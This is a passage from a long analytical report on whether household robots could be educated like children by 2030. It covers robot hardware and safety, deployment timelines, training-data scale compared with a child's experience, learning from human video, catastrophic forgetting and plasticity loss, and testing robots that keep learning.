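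An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem, because a balancing robot falls over when someone cuts its power. Rethink Robotics had a milder version of this problem with its robot arms, which could have dropped onto a person when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that made each motor act as a brake when that happened. Brooks thinks there may be a similar solution for legs, but someone still has to invent it.

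He says many manufacturers are making their humanoids lighter, which reduces the danger but also limits what they can carry. A light robot could not support an elderly person getting out of a bath. Padding would soften a blow but would not reduce the robot's weight. Wheels look like a better solution for now. Holson favours "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base and don't collapse when they lose power. Brooks also expects successful humanoids to have wheels instead of feet.

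Makers of walking robots are more hopeful. Below Brooks's essay, a commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, wrote that 24 months was a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. That would be late 2027, and making a robot safe in a home with children is harder.

The danger of falling matters little for the weak version, because a robot on wheels can load a dishwasher. It also matters little for the middle version, which does not need a full-size body. Falling is more of a problem for the strong version, since a robot that runs errands will meet kerbs and stairs. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot suitable for homes that could cope with clutter and even a single step.

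A well-made robot arm could already survive a ten-year upbringing. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, one of Rethink's robots, that had run for 35,236 hours when it stopped work at an Oregon factory in late 2025, which is about twelve years at eight hours a day. Fingers are more of a problem because, according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed ones that are strong and durable enough for industry. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

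He also complains that humanoids have batteries that last minutes, cannot recharge themselves and need help getting up after a fall. He gives no measurements, and these claims may not apply to every model. A short battery life would be more of a nuisance than a barrier for the weak version, in which a lesson might take ten minutes, but a bigger obstacle for a robot that is supposed to learn all day.

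Brooks expects only a limited fall in the price of robot bodies. Electronics became cheaper as engineers shrank the components, but a robot's frame and motors must still be strong enough to lift a full pan. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter. A $20,000 robot would then cost $5,000.

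This weakens the economic case for educating one robot and copying the result. Copying its education would cost almost nothing, but each new robot would need its own body. Still, a price cut that large could bring a useful robot within reach of many households, and mass production might make bodies cheaper for reasons unrelated to their size. Price is a reason to expect slow adoption, but it doesn't rule out any version of the scenario.

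### From a demonstration to a product

Even if engineers solve all these problems in the laboratory by 2028, Brooks would not expect many people to have a teachable robot by 2030. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed at which products spread. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes even longer because companies also have to build factories, supply chains and customer support.

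Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the cars in the city. Brooks has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by company executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

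Holson similarly compares home robots to Waymo's cars, which were driving on public roads in 2009, though he could not buy a ride until 2024. If home robots took as long after the Robot Olympics, they would reach customers around 2040. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but in early 2026 he said at least six, which would mean 2032 at the soonest.

Robots could progress faster than self-driving cars did because many of their mistakes would be less serious. A car that misjudges a junction can kill someone, while a slow robot on wheels is more likely to break a plate. Owners might therefore accept a robot that is still learning, much as they accept a child who is. But homes vary more than roads do, and Brooks complains that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations are like film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people in the way.

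At the 2026 robot games in Beijing, humanoids beat Usain Bolt's sprint record and the human standing high jump record, but Scientific American cautioned that such specialised machines may fail at tasks as basic as folding laundry. Brooks told the magazine that when people see a robot do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has a person's general competence. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the non-sporting events were the real test. Small problems caused trouble there, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted. In his view, the hardest part for a robot is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

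A robot that cannot notice its own mistakes is also hard to teach, because its owner has to watch every attempt. Remote staff can do some of the watching. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published comments from a customer that uses its models to pack orders. The customer reported higher success rates and faster work with π0.6, and less fatigue for the team that steps in remotely. These robots do real work outside the laboratory, but they still need human help, even in a much more predictable setting than a family kitchen. According to Brooks, humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involve remote operators too.

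Some people in the industry share Brooks's caution. He cites a Wall Street Journal report in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed because the technology it needed was not yet good enough.

The deployment argument gives strong reason to doubt that millions of households will teach their own robots by 2030. It counts much less against the weak version, which needs only a robot that an ordinary person can teach, even if just a few hundred people own one. The strong version requires an education that takes years, and a family that bought its first dependable robot in 2032 could not begin until then. A laboratory willing to put up with breakdowns could start sooner.

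## How much experience a child needs and how much a robot needs

A laboratory that started to educate a robot now would have about four years before the end of 2030. Whether that is long enough depends partly on how much experience an education takes. The largest collections of robot training data already contain far more hours than a five-year-old has been awake, but robots trained on them still can't do much of what a five-year-old can. Either the robots learn less from each hour, or their training data lacks something that a child's experience includes.

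### A child's hours

A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had about 21,900 waking hours by her fifth birthday (12 × 365 × 5). Twelve is a round figure, and babies are usually awake for less. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* used motion sensors to record babies' leg movements for 8 to 13 hours at a time, and many of the babies were awake for seven to ten of those hours. One three-month-old moved each leg roughly 20,000 times in nine and a half waking hours.

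Learning to walk takes a similar amount of practice. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that children aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. At that rate, six hours of play a day would add up to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. The children walked in short bursts along irregular paths, so their practice was also varied.

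### A robot's hours

In September 2025, *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* (Levin, 2025) put the relevant open collections of robot data, including DROID and Open X-Embodiment, at about 5,000 hours combined, or about fourteen months of a child's waking life. Levin works for Scale AI, which sells such data and so benefits from a shortage.

Companies have since gathered much more by recording people instead of robots. *EgoScale* (2026), from the chip maker Nvidia, used over 20,000 hours of video. The start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, 2025) and its successor, GEN-1, on over half a million. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims over a million hours for its DYNA-2 model. The last column of the table divides each total by 21,900.

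| Training data | Hours | Contents | Five-year childhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open robot datasets | About 5,000 | Robots' movements and camera images | 0.2 |
| EgoScale | Over 20,000 | First-person video of people, with their hand movements | 0.9 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | People handling objects in homes and workplaces | 12 |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | The same, from wearable devices | 23 |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | First-person video of people | 46 |

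These recorded hours differ from a child's experience. A child chooses what to try, feels what happens and can try again differently. The people in the recordings are mostly doing things they already know how to do, with hands that work differently from a robot's. The recordings also come from thousands of unconnected people, so they don't follow one learner from first attempt to competence.

Some of the recordings come from people who film their own housework. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes Micro1, a company whose contractors, about 4,000 people in 71 countries, strap phones to their heads and send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Arian Sadeghi, a vice-president at Micro1, told Yang that robots would need "probably billions of hours" for simple chores alone, before learning to deal with people. The founder of Objectways,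 another data company, found that only about half the footage he received was usable.

Sadeghi's remark about people points to something robots won't learn from more laundry videos. *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (Stefik, 2024) considers a robot that feeds a strawberry to a disabled person. The robot has to spear the berry without squashing it, but also notice whether the person is still swallowing or has shaken her head. Contractors who film themselves folding towels don't record interactions like this.

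China's robot training grounds add to the supply. Chen cites an incomplete count by a Chinese research institute, which found 70 or more in use at the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are still extremely short of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots he knew of contained about one year of recordings, which a team with many robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

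The size of the first figure is easy to check. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The comparison is more doubtful because it assumes that an hour of movement teaches a robot about as much as an hour of reading teaches a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does. Goldberg also counts only recordings that combine video with a robot's motion commands, which excludes most of the human data in the table. His figure of 100,000 years holds only if people keep collecting data at the same rate.

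Micro1's contractors alone now send in about 219 years of video a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 460 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take just under nine. So if companies can use human video in place of robot recordings, the gap could close within a decade or so, though probably not by 2030. Sadeghi's guess is similar, since 100,000 years is about 876 million hours.

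In November 2025, Generalist AI announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It was then adding over 10,000 hours of data a week. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect large-scale training to produce robot butlers and surgeons within a few years. Goldberg agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but questions how soon.

He doubts that the obvious shortcuts, simulation and online video, will work. OpenAI used the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. But an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, and simulators do not model contact and friction that accurately. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

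Goldberg would instead combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots are reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while doing it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. This is almost nine times as long as a five-year-old has been awake, but nearly all of it comes from sorting packages. Construction Physics points out that working robots tend to repeat the same task under similar conditions, which makes their recordings much less useful for training.

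Children are good evidence that learning in general doesn't require 100,000 years of experience. A five-year-old has been awake for only two and a half years. Her brain evolved to learn, so her example doesn't prove that a robot could learn as quickly from nothing. But it suggests that better learning methods could close much of the gap without more data.

### Whether more data brings predictable gains

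Companies are spending heavily on data partly because they expect steady returns. Several recent experiments support them. In *HumanScale* (2026), researchers pretrained models on between 100 and 5,000 hours of first-person human video and then trained them on robot tasks. The models' errors in predicting the robot's movements fell roughly according to this formula:

L = a − b ln(D)

L is the error, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same amount. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours reduces the error as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but requires ten times as many extra hours.

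*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots' success rates. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the success rate was 69.5% without human video, 71.2% with 100 hours of it and 80.0% with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, the rate rose by about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. If this trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 1.9 million hours and 99% about 200 million. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it shows why even a predictable gain may require an impractical amount of video.

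Training a robot on the task itself can make it reliable with less data. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without pretraining scored 19%. The company also improved its training methods and used more computing power for GEN-1, so the gain over GEN-0 didn't come from more data alone. It chose the tasks and says that others it tried didn't reach 99%.

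A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* examines Dyna's results for 14 tasks. The average score rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. But the robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, and with a million it scored 90%. Engineers could have predicted the average fairly well without guessing that this task was about to become possible. This makes forecasts for 2030 harder, because a chore that looks hopeless now may need only one more tenfold increase in data, or it may need several.

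The total number of hours is a crude measure of experience. *HumanEgo* (2026) used 30 minutes of either human video or teleoperation to train the same model to serve bread. The model succeeded 95% of the time with the video and 65% with the teleoperation, partly because people move more smoothly and waste less time when they use their own hands. *Ego4WAM* (2026) compared adding hours of the same 500 tasks with adding new kinds of task, up to 6,000, and found that the two improved different abilities. Generalist AI found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume. A toddler's short, irregular walks may therefore be a better pattern for robot training than hours of identical box folding.

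### Learning by watching people

An owner would find it much easier to do a chore while the robot watched than to steer the robot through it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a laboratory version of this kind of teaching with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model.

Researchers gave people head and wrist cameras and recorded 14 hours of four chores. Software tracked the head camera and 17 points on each hand, then converted their movements into the kind the robot's arms make. It couldn't reliably judge how far a hand had closed, so the model had to learn when to grip from robot recordings. The team fine-tuned the model on equal parts human video and robot recordings of the most similar chore. For each chore, the situation used in the test appeared only in the human video.

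| Chore | New element in the human video | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes this as roughly a twofold improvement, which fits the spice rack and dresser tasks better than the other two. The egg task is the closest to a real lesson, because the robot could already put eggs in cartons and people showed it a rule about which egg goes where.

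Human video only helped models with broad experience of robots. Kareer and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on different shares of the company's robot data. Human video didn't help models trained on none or a quarter of the data, but it considerably helped those trained on three-quarters or more. The less experienced models represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated, while the more experienced ones represented them similarly. This resembles the snowball effect that Turing hoped for.

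Generalist AI and Dyna, however, pretrained their models without any robot data. The results may be compatible, because both companies used far more human data and still added some robot data for particular tasks. Generalist AI also recorded some of its demonstrations with handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's hands more than human hands do.

The human videos in Physical Intelligence's experiment were also quite unlike ordinary life. People repeated each chore for three to five hours and tried to keep their hands in view. That is too long for an owner to spend demonstrating one chore, and engineers still had to fine-tune the model afterwards.

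By August 2026, Generalist AI had a model that could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training (*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*). It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, including opening zips and jars. After five minutes of demonstrations and a very short round of training, the average rose to 83%. In some cases, the robot could copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras.

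This is closer to the dishwasher owner's demonstration than anything from Physical Intelligence, and it is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn a movement without hundreds of attempts. But the company behind it tested its own model on short, simple tasks, and loading a dishwasher takes much longer than 12 seconds. The demonstration also has to fit into a 30-second memory along with whatever the robot is seeing. Once the demonstration leaves that memory, the robot loses the lesson unless someone saves the demonstration or trains the model on it.

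The lesson can be brief because the manufacturer has already provided an enormous amount of experience. GEN-1.5 had been in training for over eight months. This works well for the weak version, since one company can pay for the pretraining and every owner benefits. Pretraining does little for the middle version, which requires a robot to start with almost nothing.

### Learning from as little as a child gets

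Some researchers have instead limited a model to roughly what a child gets. Entrants to BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers base these limits on estimates that children hear about two to seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five. The biggest language models train on hundreds of thousands of times as much.

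In the organisers' language tests, the best entries in the first competition beat some models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn a good deal of grammar, at least, from a child-sized amount of text. Many entrants also arranged the text from easy to hard, as a school would, but this mostly brought little or no improvement. That makes it less likely that a well-ordered curriculum can make up for a lack of data, though order may matter more for a robot, which needs to reach before it can stack, than for a language model. In the 2024 competition, none of the entries that learnt from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' models.

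In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. The model learnt to match what the child saw with what adults were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

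These experiments suggest that children's input contains more usable information than the data gap implies. But the models only learnt language or the names of things. They couldn't reach for a ball, ask what it was called or find out what happens when it rolls off a table. Robots that do act have so far needed a lot of practice to learn simple skills. The curious robots in Okinawa, for example, took about 60,000 simulated attempts to learn six verbs. Nobody has yet built a robot that can learn roughly what a toddler knows from a child-sized amount of experience.

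### What one robot's education would cost

Suppose a robot needs one-on-one teaching for as many hours as a five-year-old has been awake. At $20 an hour, those 21,900 hours would cost $438,000. No family would pay that for a machine with the abilities of a five-year-old, but a manufacturer might, because it could copy the result. Divided among 10,000 robots, the teaching would cost $43.80 each. Even if the company had to educate ten robots to get one good one, the cost would be $438 per copy, about 2% of the price of a $20,000 body.

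So copying largely answers the objection that teachers are too expensive. Each copy would still need some teaching to suit its body and household. A company would also have to examine the original very carefully, since any bad habit it had learned would be copied into all 10,000 homes.

Saving time is harder. Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at Australia's national science agency, told Radcliffe and Green (2026) that "one minute of data takes one minute of real time." Fleet learning gets around this by using many robots at once. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would log 21,900 hours in just over two days.

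However, each robot would then have had only about 22 hours of experience. This doesn't matter for things that robots can learn in any order, such as how different cupboard doors open. They would learn more about doors from a thousand kitchens than from five years in one. But if a robot has to understand kitchens before it can learn to shop for a meal, a thousand robots can't learn both at the same time. A robot that updated its model every night for five years would have about 1,800 chances to build on what it had already learnt, while the fleet would have only two.

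A smaller fleet could be a compromise. Twenty robots working ten hours a day would need about 110 days to log the same number of hours. If they shared what they had learnt every night, each day's round of practice could build on the last. It is unknown whether 110 rounds would be enough for a general education. Physical Intelligence's robots got much better at a job with boxes in two rounds, but that was the only job they were practising.

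Pooling experience across robots works least well for learning about particular people. A child learns over years that her grandfather is joking when he sounds cross but her brother means it. A fleet can learn that some people joke this way, but a robot still needs time with the family to find out which ones.

The strong version therefore depends on one robot, or a small group, learning for a long time. A robot doesn't need to sleep, so teachers working in shifts could teach it for 20 hours a day, or 21,900 hours in three years. To finish by the end of 2030, a laboratory would have to begin by the end of 2027 with a method that worked the first time, and the robot would have to learn as well in its third year as in its first.

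## Whether a robot can keep learning for years

An eight-year-old can make a sandwich partly because she learnt to grip things as a baby and to follow instructions as a toddler. Learning to talk didn't make her forget how to grip, and she can still learn to ride a bicycle. Neural networks are much worse at keeping old skills and learning new ones, and they have two problems that could each waste three years of good teaching. Training a network on a new task can wipe out an old one (catastrophic forgetting), and long training can leave it unable to learn much at all (loss of plasticity).

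### How a new lesson erases an old one

A network stores what it has learnt in its parameters, which are also called weights. It has no separate place for each lesson, so different tasks share the same weights. Suppose a very simple robot uses only two weights, "base" and "extra", to decide how hard to grip:

grip = base + extra × heavy

A simple robot could calculate its grip in newtons as base + extra × heavy, where "heavy" is 1 for a heavy object and 0 for a light one. The two weights, base and extra, start at zero. The robot first learns to lift a pan, which takes a grip of 10 newtons. Both weights affect the result equally, so training raises each of them to 5. The robot then learns to lift wine glasses, which take only 2 newtons. Only the base weight affects the grip on a light object, so training lowers it from 5 to 2 and leaves the extra weight at 5. When the robot goes back to the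 pan, it grips with 2 + 5 = 7 newtons and drops it.

A base of 2 newtons and an extra of 8 would have worked for both objects. Training didn't produce these values because the robot was practising only with glasses, so it got no feedback that the pan still needed 10 newtons.

Robot models have billions of weights, but they can fail in the same way. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knows. He said that Cursor, which makes programming software, avoids this by updating its models on large batches of data from many users. A robot that learns from one family can't use this method because it lacks data from many users.

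### How a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity makes it harder for a robot to learn new tasks. A robot with this problem might still remember how to lift a pan but never learn to lift a wine glass, however much it practiced.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the same network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

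The network sorted up to 88% of the pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind that only adds up weighted inputs, and with some settings it did worse. A robot that learnt one new thing a day would reach its 2,000th lesson in about five and a half years. The comparison is loose, since these networks were far smaller than a robot model and household lessons have more in common with each other than the picture tasks did.

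Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, a standard reinforcement learning method performed worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps but was failing every attempt after 20 million. Most of the network's units, the simple elements that pass signals to one another, had become inactive.

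Their remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, starts with random weights and then adjusts them to reduce errors. The initial variety gradually disappears. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by resetting units that the network hardly uses. It keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of output × total size of outgoing weights

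A unit scores low if it is usually inactive or if its signals have little effect on other units. When the software resets a unit, it gives it random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb what the network has learnt. The new unit therefore starts with a score of zero and would normally be the next to be reset, so the software exempts it from resets for a while. The process is slow, and in one experiment the software reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

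Continual backpropagation preserved the ability to learn in the ImageNet tasks and largely preserved it in the walking robot. In another experiment, a network learnt to recognise 100 categories of picture, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation closed this gap. A simpler method, which penalises large weights, also kept a network learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Loss of plasticity therefore looks treatable, at least in small networks.

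But these experiments tested whether networks could learn new things, not whether they remembered old ones. In the ImageNet series, nobody checked whether the network could still tell cats from houses. Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" relies on a further idea, giving each weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an example. The network would also learn the step sizes, and most would be tiny, so a new lesson would leave most weights almost unchanged.

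This wouldn't help the robot with two weights, because it has nowhere else to store the lesson about glasses. A large network has much more room. Sutton's solution is plausible, but he told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed still hope to build it, so his confidence is not evidence that it works in a robot.

### How much robot models forget

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which means mixing some old data into each new round of training. If the robot with two weights practised with pans and glasses together, it would arrive at a base of 2 and an extra of 8. But the stored data grows with every task, and for a household robot it may include years of video from inside someone's home.

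Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested replay on two pretrained models, Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. In simulation, the models learnt ten tasks in a row from demonstrations, and the researchers kept testing them on the earlier ones. They measured forgetting like this:

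forgetting = success just after learning a task − average success on it after later tasks

When the researchers replayed 20% of the old data, π0 forgot nothing on average, GR00T lost about 3 percentage points, and a small network without pretraining lost about 25. With 2%, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small networks 40 to 50. With 0.2%, they all forgot almost everything.

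Even then, π0 retained much of its knowledge. It regained its best performance on an old task in 6% to 11% of the original training time, while the small network usually needed longer than it had the first time. The part of π0 that interprets pictures and words caused more of the forgetting than the part that generates movements. A robot that has forgotten how to load the dishwasher may therefore still be able to make the movements but no longer connect them properly with what it sees. However, relearning used all the original demonstrations, so the manufacturer would have to keep them or the owner would have to give the lesson again.

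Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, managed without any old data. They froze a pretrained model's weights and trained a small addition, using a method known as LoRA:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is a grid of original weights, and B and A are two much thinner grids. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, training adjusts only 64,000 numbers. Engineers can add the product of B and A to W₀ afterwards, so the model doesn't grow.

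Practice was also important. The simulated robot tried each task itself and received a reward only when it succeeded. On three sets of tasks, it forgot less than 2% on average and finished with success rates of 81% to 93%, compared with 86% to 96% for models that trained on all the tasks at once. Forgetting also stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks.

The table compares some of the results. The two teams used different sets of simulated tasks, so small differences between their figures mean little.

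| Study | Model | Training | Old data replayed | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huihan Liu and colleagues | GR00T N1.5 | Imitation | None | 75 |
| Huihan Liu and colleagues | GR00T N1.5 | Imitation | 20% | 0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation with LoRA | None | 79 |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Practice without LoRA | None | 41 |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Practice with LoRA | None | 0.3 |

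Both teams found severe forgetting when a model learnt by imitation without replay. Hu and colleagues explain that a demonstration can require large changes to the model because it may show movements the model would almost never have chosen. Practice mostly makes a robot repeat the successful things it already does some of the time. A larger model also helps. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured how much new training would interfere with old knowledge at 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for a small one.

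Before any practice, the robot already succeeded in more than half of its attempts on each set of tasks. The same explanation suggests that practice would have little to reinforce if the robot had never made the movement for opening a jar. Jin found a similar limit when he tried to steer a pretrained model around obstacles. Owners will often want to show a robot something it can't do at all, and forgetting is worst in those cases.

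In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Yuan Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to combine practice with demonstrations. Their model generates several possible movements for each recorded situation, and software rewards those closest to what the demonstrator did. The model can then learn from its own movements without trying them on a robot. This method raised the model's average success rate on simulated tasks learnt in sequence by 22% compared with ordinary imitation.

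Stricter protection against forgetting can hinder learning. Hu and colleagues also tried restricting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. On one set of tasks, this reduced the final success rate from 81% to 66%. Giving each task its own module prevented forgetting completely, but practice on one task couldn't help with another. That might suit an owner who wants the dishwasher and the washing machine kept apart, but not the strong version, in which cooking lessons are supposed to make shopping easier.

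Robot training can also damage the general knowledge that a model gained from pictures and text. A robot might learn to load a dishwasher but get worse at recognising a wooden spoon. Some engineers prevent this by freezing the original model while they train the part that produces movements. *Actions as Language* (2025) proposes first describing the recorded movements in ordinary words, so that they resemble what the model already knows, and then training the model on those descriptions with LoRA.

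These studies suggest that forgetting is a manageable problem for the weak version. An owner might teach a robot 30 chores, and simulated robots have already learnt that many tasks in a row. Learning from years of varied lessons would be a much bigger step, and researchers don't know whether practice with LoRA would preserve plasticity for that long. Juliani and Ash (2024) point out in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that plasticity loss has received less attention in the kind of reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues used, where a model learns from its own current behaviour.

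Physical robots are further behind. In the experiments described so far, the longest clear case of a physical robot learning continuously is the Atari robot's six hours on a single game. Physical Intelligence's robots practised assembling boxes for longer, perhaps 320 hours in all, but engineers restarted from the original pretrained model after each round. No laboratory appears to have published a run in which a physical robot learnt one chore after another for even a month without forgetting the earlier ones.

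### What a robot can remember without retraining

A robot can also store lessons outside its weights. MEM, a memory system Physical Intelligence announced on 3 March 2026, keeps notes and a compressed record of recent video. With MEM, a robot can follow a recipe, or try opening a fridge door from the other side after its first attempt fails.

According to Physical Intelligence, a robot can't feasibly keep everything it has seen over minutes or hours in memory, and a badly designed memory can make it perform worse. The robot may learn a false connection between earlier events and what it should do next. For example, if people in the training recordings always paused before opening the fridge, a robot that remembered pausing might open the fridge whether or not it needed anything.

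The company says MEM allows robots to do complex tasks that take more than ten minutes. This is useful for making a sandwich, but remembering a lesson for a year would require a memory about 35,000 times as long as the 15 minutes the system can cover. In *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, a workshop talk on MEM, Torne (2026) said that a lot of research remained to be done on handling longer sequences and compressing memories.

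Even if the manufacturer saved the notes permanently, the robot would have to find the right one among hundreds. A note about wooden spoons is useful only if the software retrieves it when the robot picks up a wooden spoon, and somebody has to delete it when the family buys spoons that can go in the dishwasher. For household rules, this seems solvable by 2030, since a computer can easily search a few hundred short notes. Physical skills are harder to save this way because they depend on the model's weights.

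### Whether retraining counts as education

Manufacturers can avoid much of the problem by collecting lessons and retraining the model from time to time. Dohare and colleagues say that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new. With a large model, this can cost millions of dollars.

For the weak version, retraining should count as education, because the owner cares whether the robot still leaves the wooden spoons out next month, not whether it has the same weights. The lesson also has to work the next evening, so the robot would need to store it in saved notes or a small added module until the next update. The manufacturer would then have to preserve the lesson in that update, even if other owners had taught their robots the opposite.

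The middle version could also include retraining, as long as the robot learnt from its own play and care. Its developers could train it overnight on what it had done that day. But if they added data from a million hours of other people's housework, the result would no longer show what a robot can learn from a childhood.

The strong version is harder to satisfy. It requires earlier lessons to make later ones easier, as Turing hoped they would. Retraining on all the old lessons can preserve them, but it won't necessarily have this effect. The robot could keep adding skills and still need as much teaching for each new subject as for the last.

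Full retraining also takes more computing as the lessons accumulate. Suppose a laboratory retrains a robot every month for three years on everything it has experienced. The first round uses one month of data and the last uses 36, so the total is 666 months' worth. If each round instead uses the new month plus a fifth of the older data, the total is 162. A laboratory could probably afford either for one robot, but a manufacturer couldn't easily do either separately for every household.

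### Testing a robot that keeps changing

A manufacturer can test a fixed model thoroughly before selling it. Once the robot learns something new, the test results may no longer apply. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models stay correct because people check them and then freeze them. He wants a machine that keeps its own knowledge coherent as it learns, but a manufacturer would still need to know that the machine was safe.

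Testing a robot only on its newest lesson wouldn't show whether it had lost other abilities. When Hu and colleagues trained their model by imitation instead of practice, its success rate on tasks outside the training sequence fell from about 52% to 1%. In a home robot, similar damage could affect safety.

Showing that accidents are rare takes a lot of testing. A robot would have to complete about 3,000 attempts without an accident to give 95% confidence that it has fewer than one accident per 1,000 attempts. At a minute per attempt, this takes 50 hours, so a robot that learnt every night couldn't finish the test before its next update. Robots with different owners would also learn different things, so ten thousand of them would soon need ten thousand separate tests. Simulation would be faster, but it models contact and friction poorly, which matters most when a robot touches someone.

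A manufacturer could reduce retesting by putting some limits outside the learning software, because engineers would not have to repeat every test of those limits after each lesson. The Atari robot's reflex cut the power to a motor regardless of the network's output, and a household robot could have similar limits on speed and force. But a speed limit can't stop a robot from putting bleach in a drinking glass or repeating something private to a visitor.

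Manufacturers will therefore probably let owners change where things go and the order in which the robot does a job, but change how it moves only through tested updates. This would allow much of the weak version. In the strong version, a robot's judgement is supposed to change as it grows up, so manufacturers would have to keep testing its judgement as well as its movements.

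## Whether robots understand objects and people well enough to be taught

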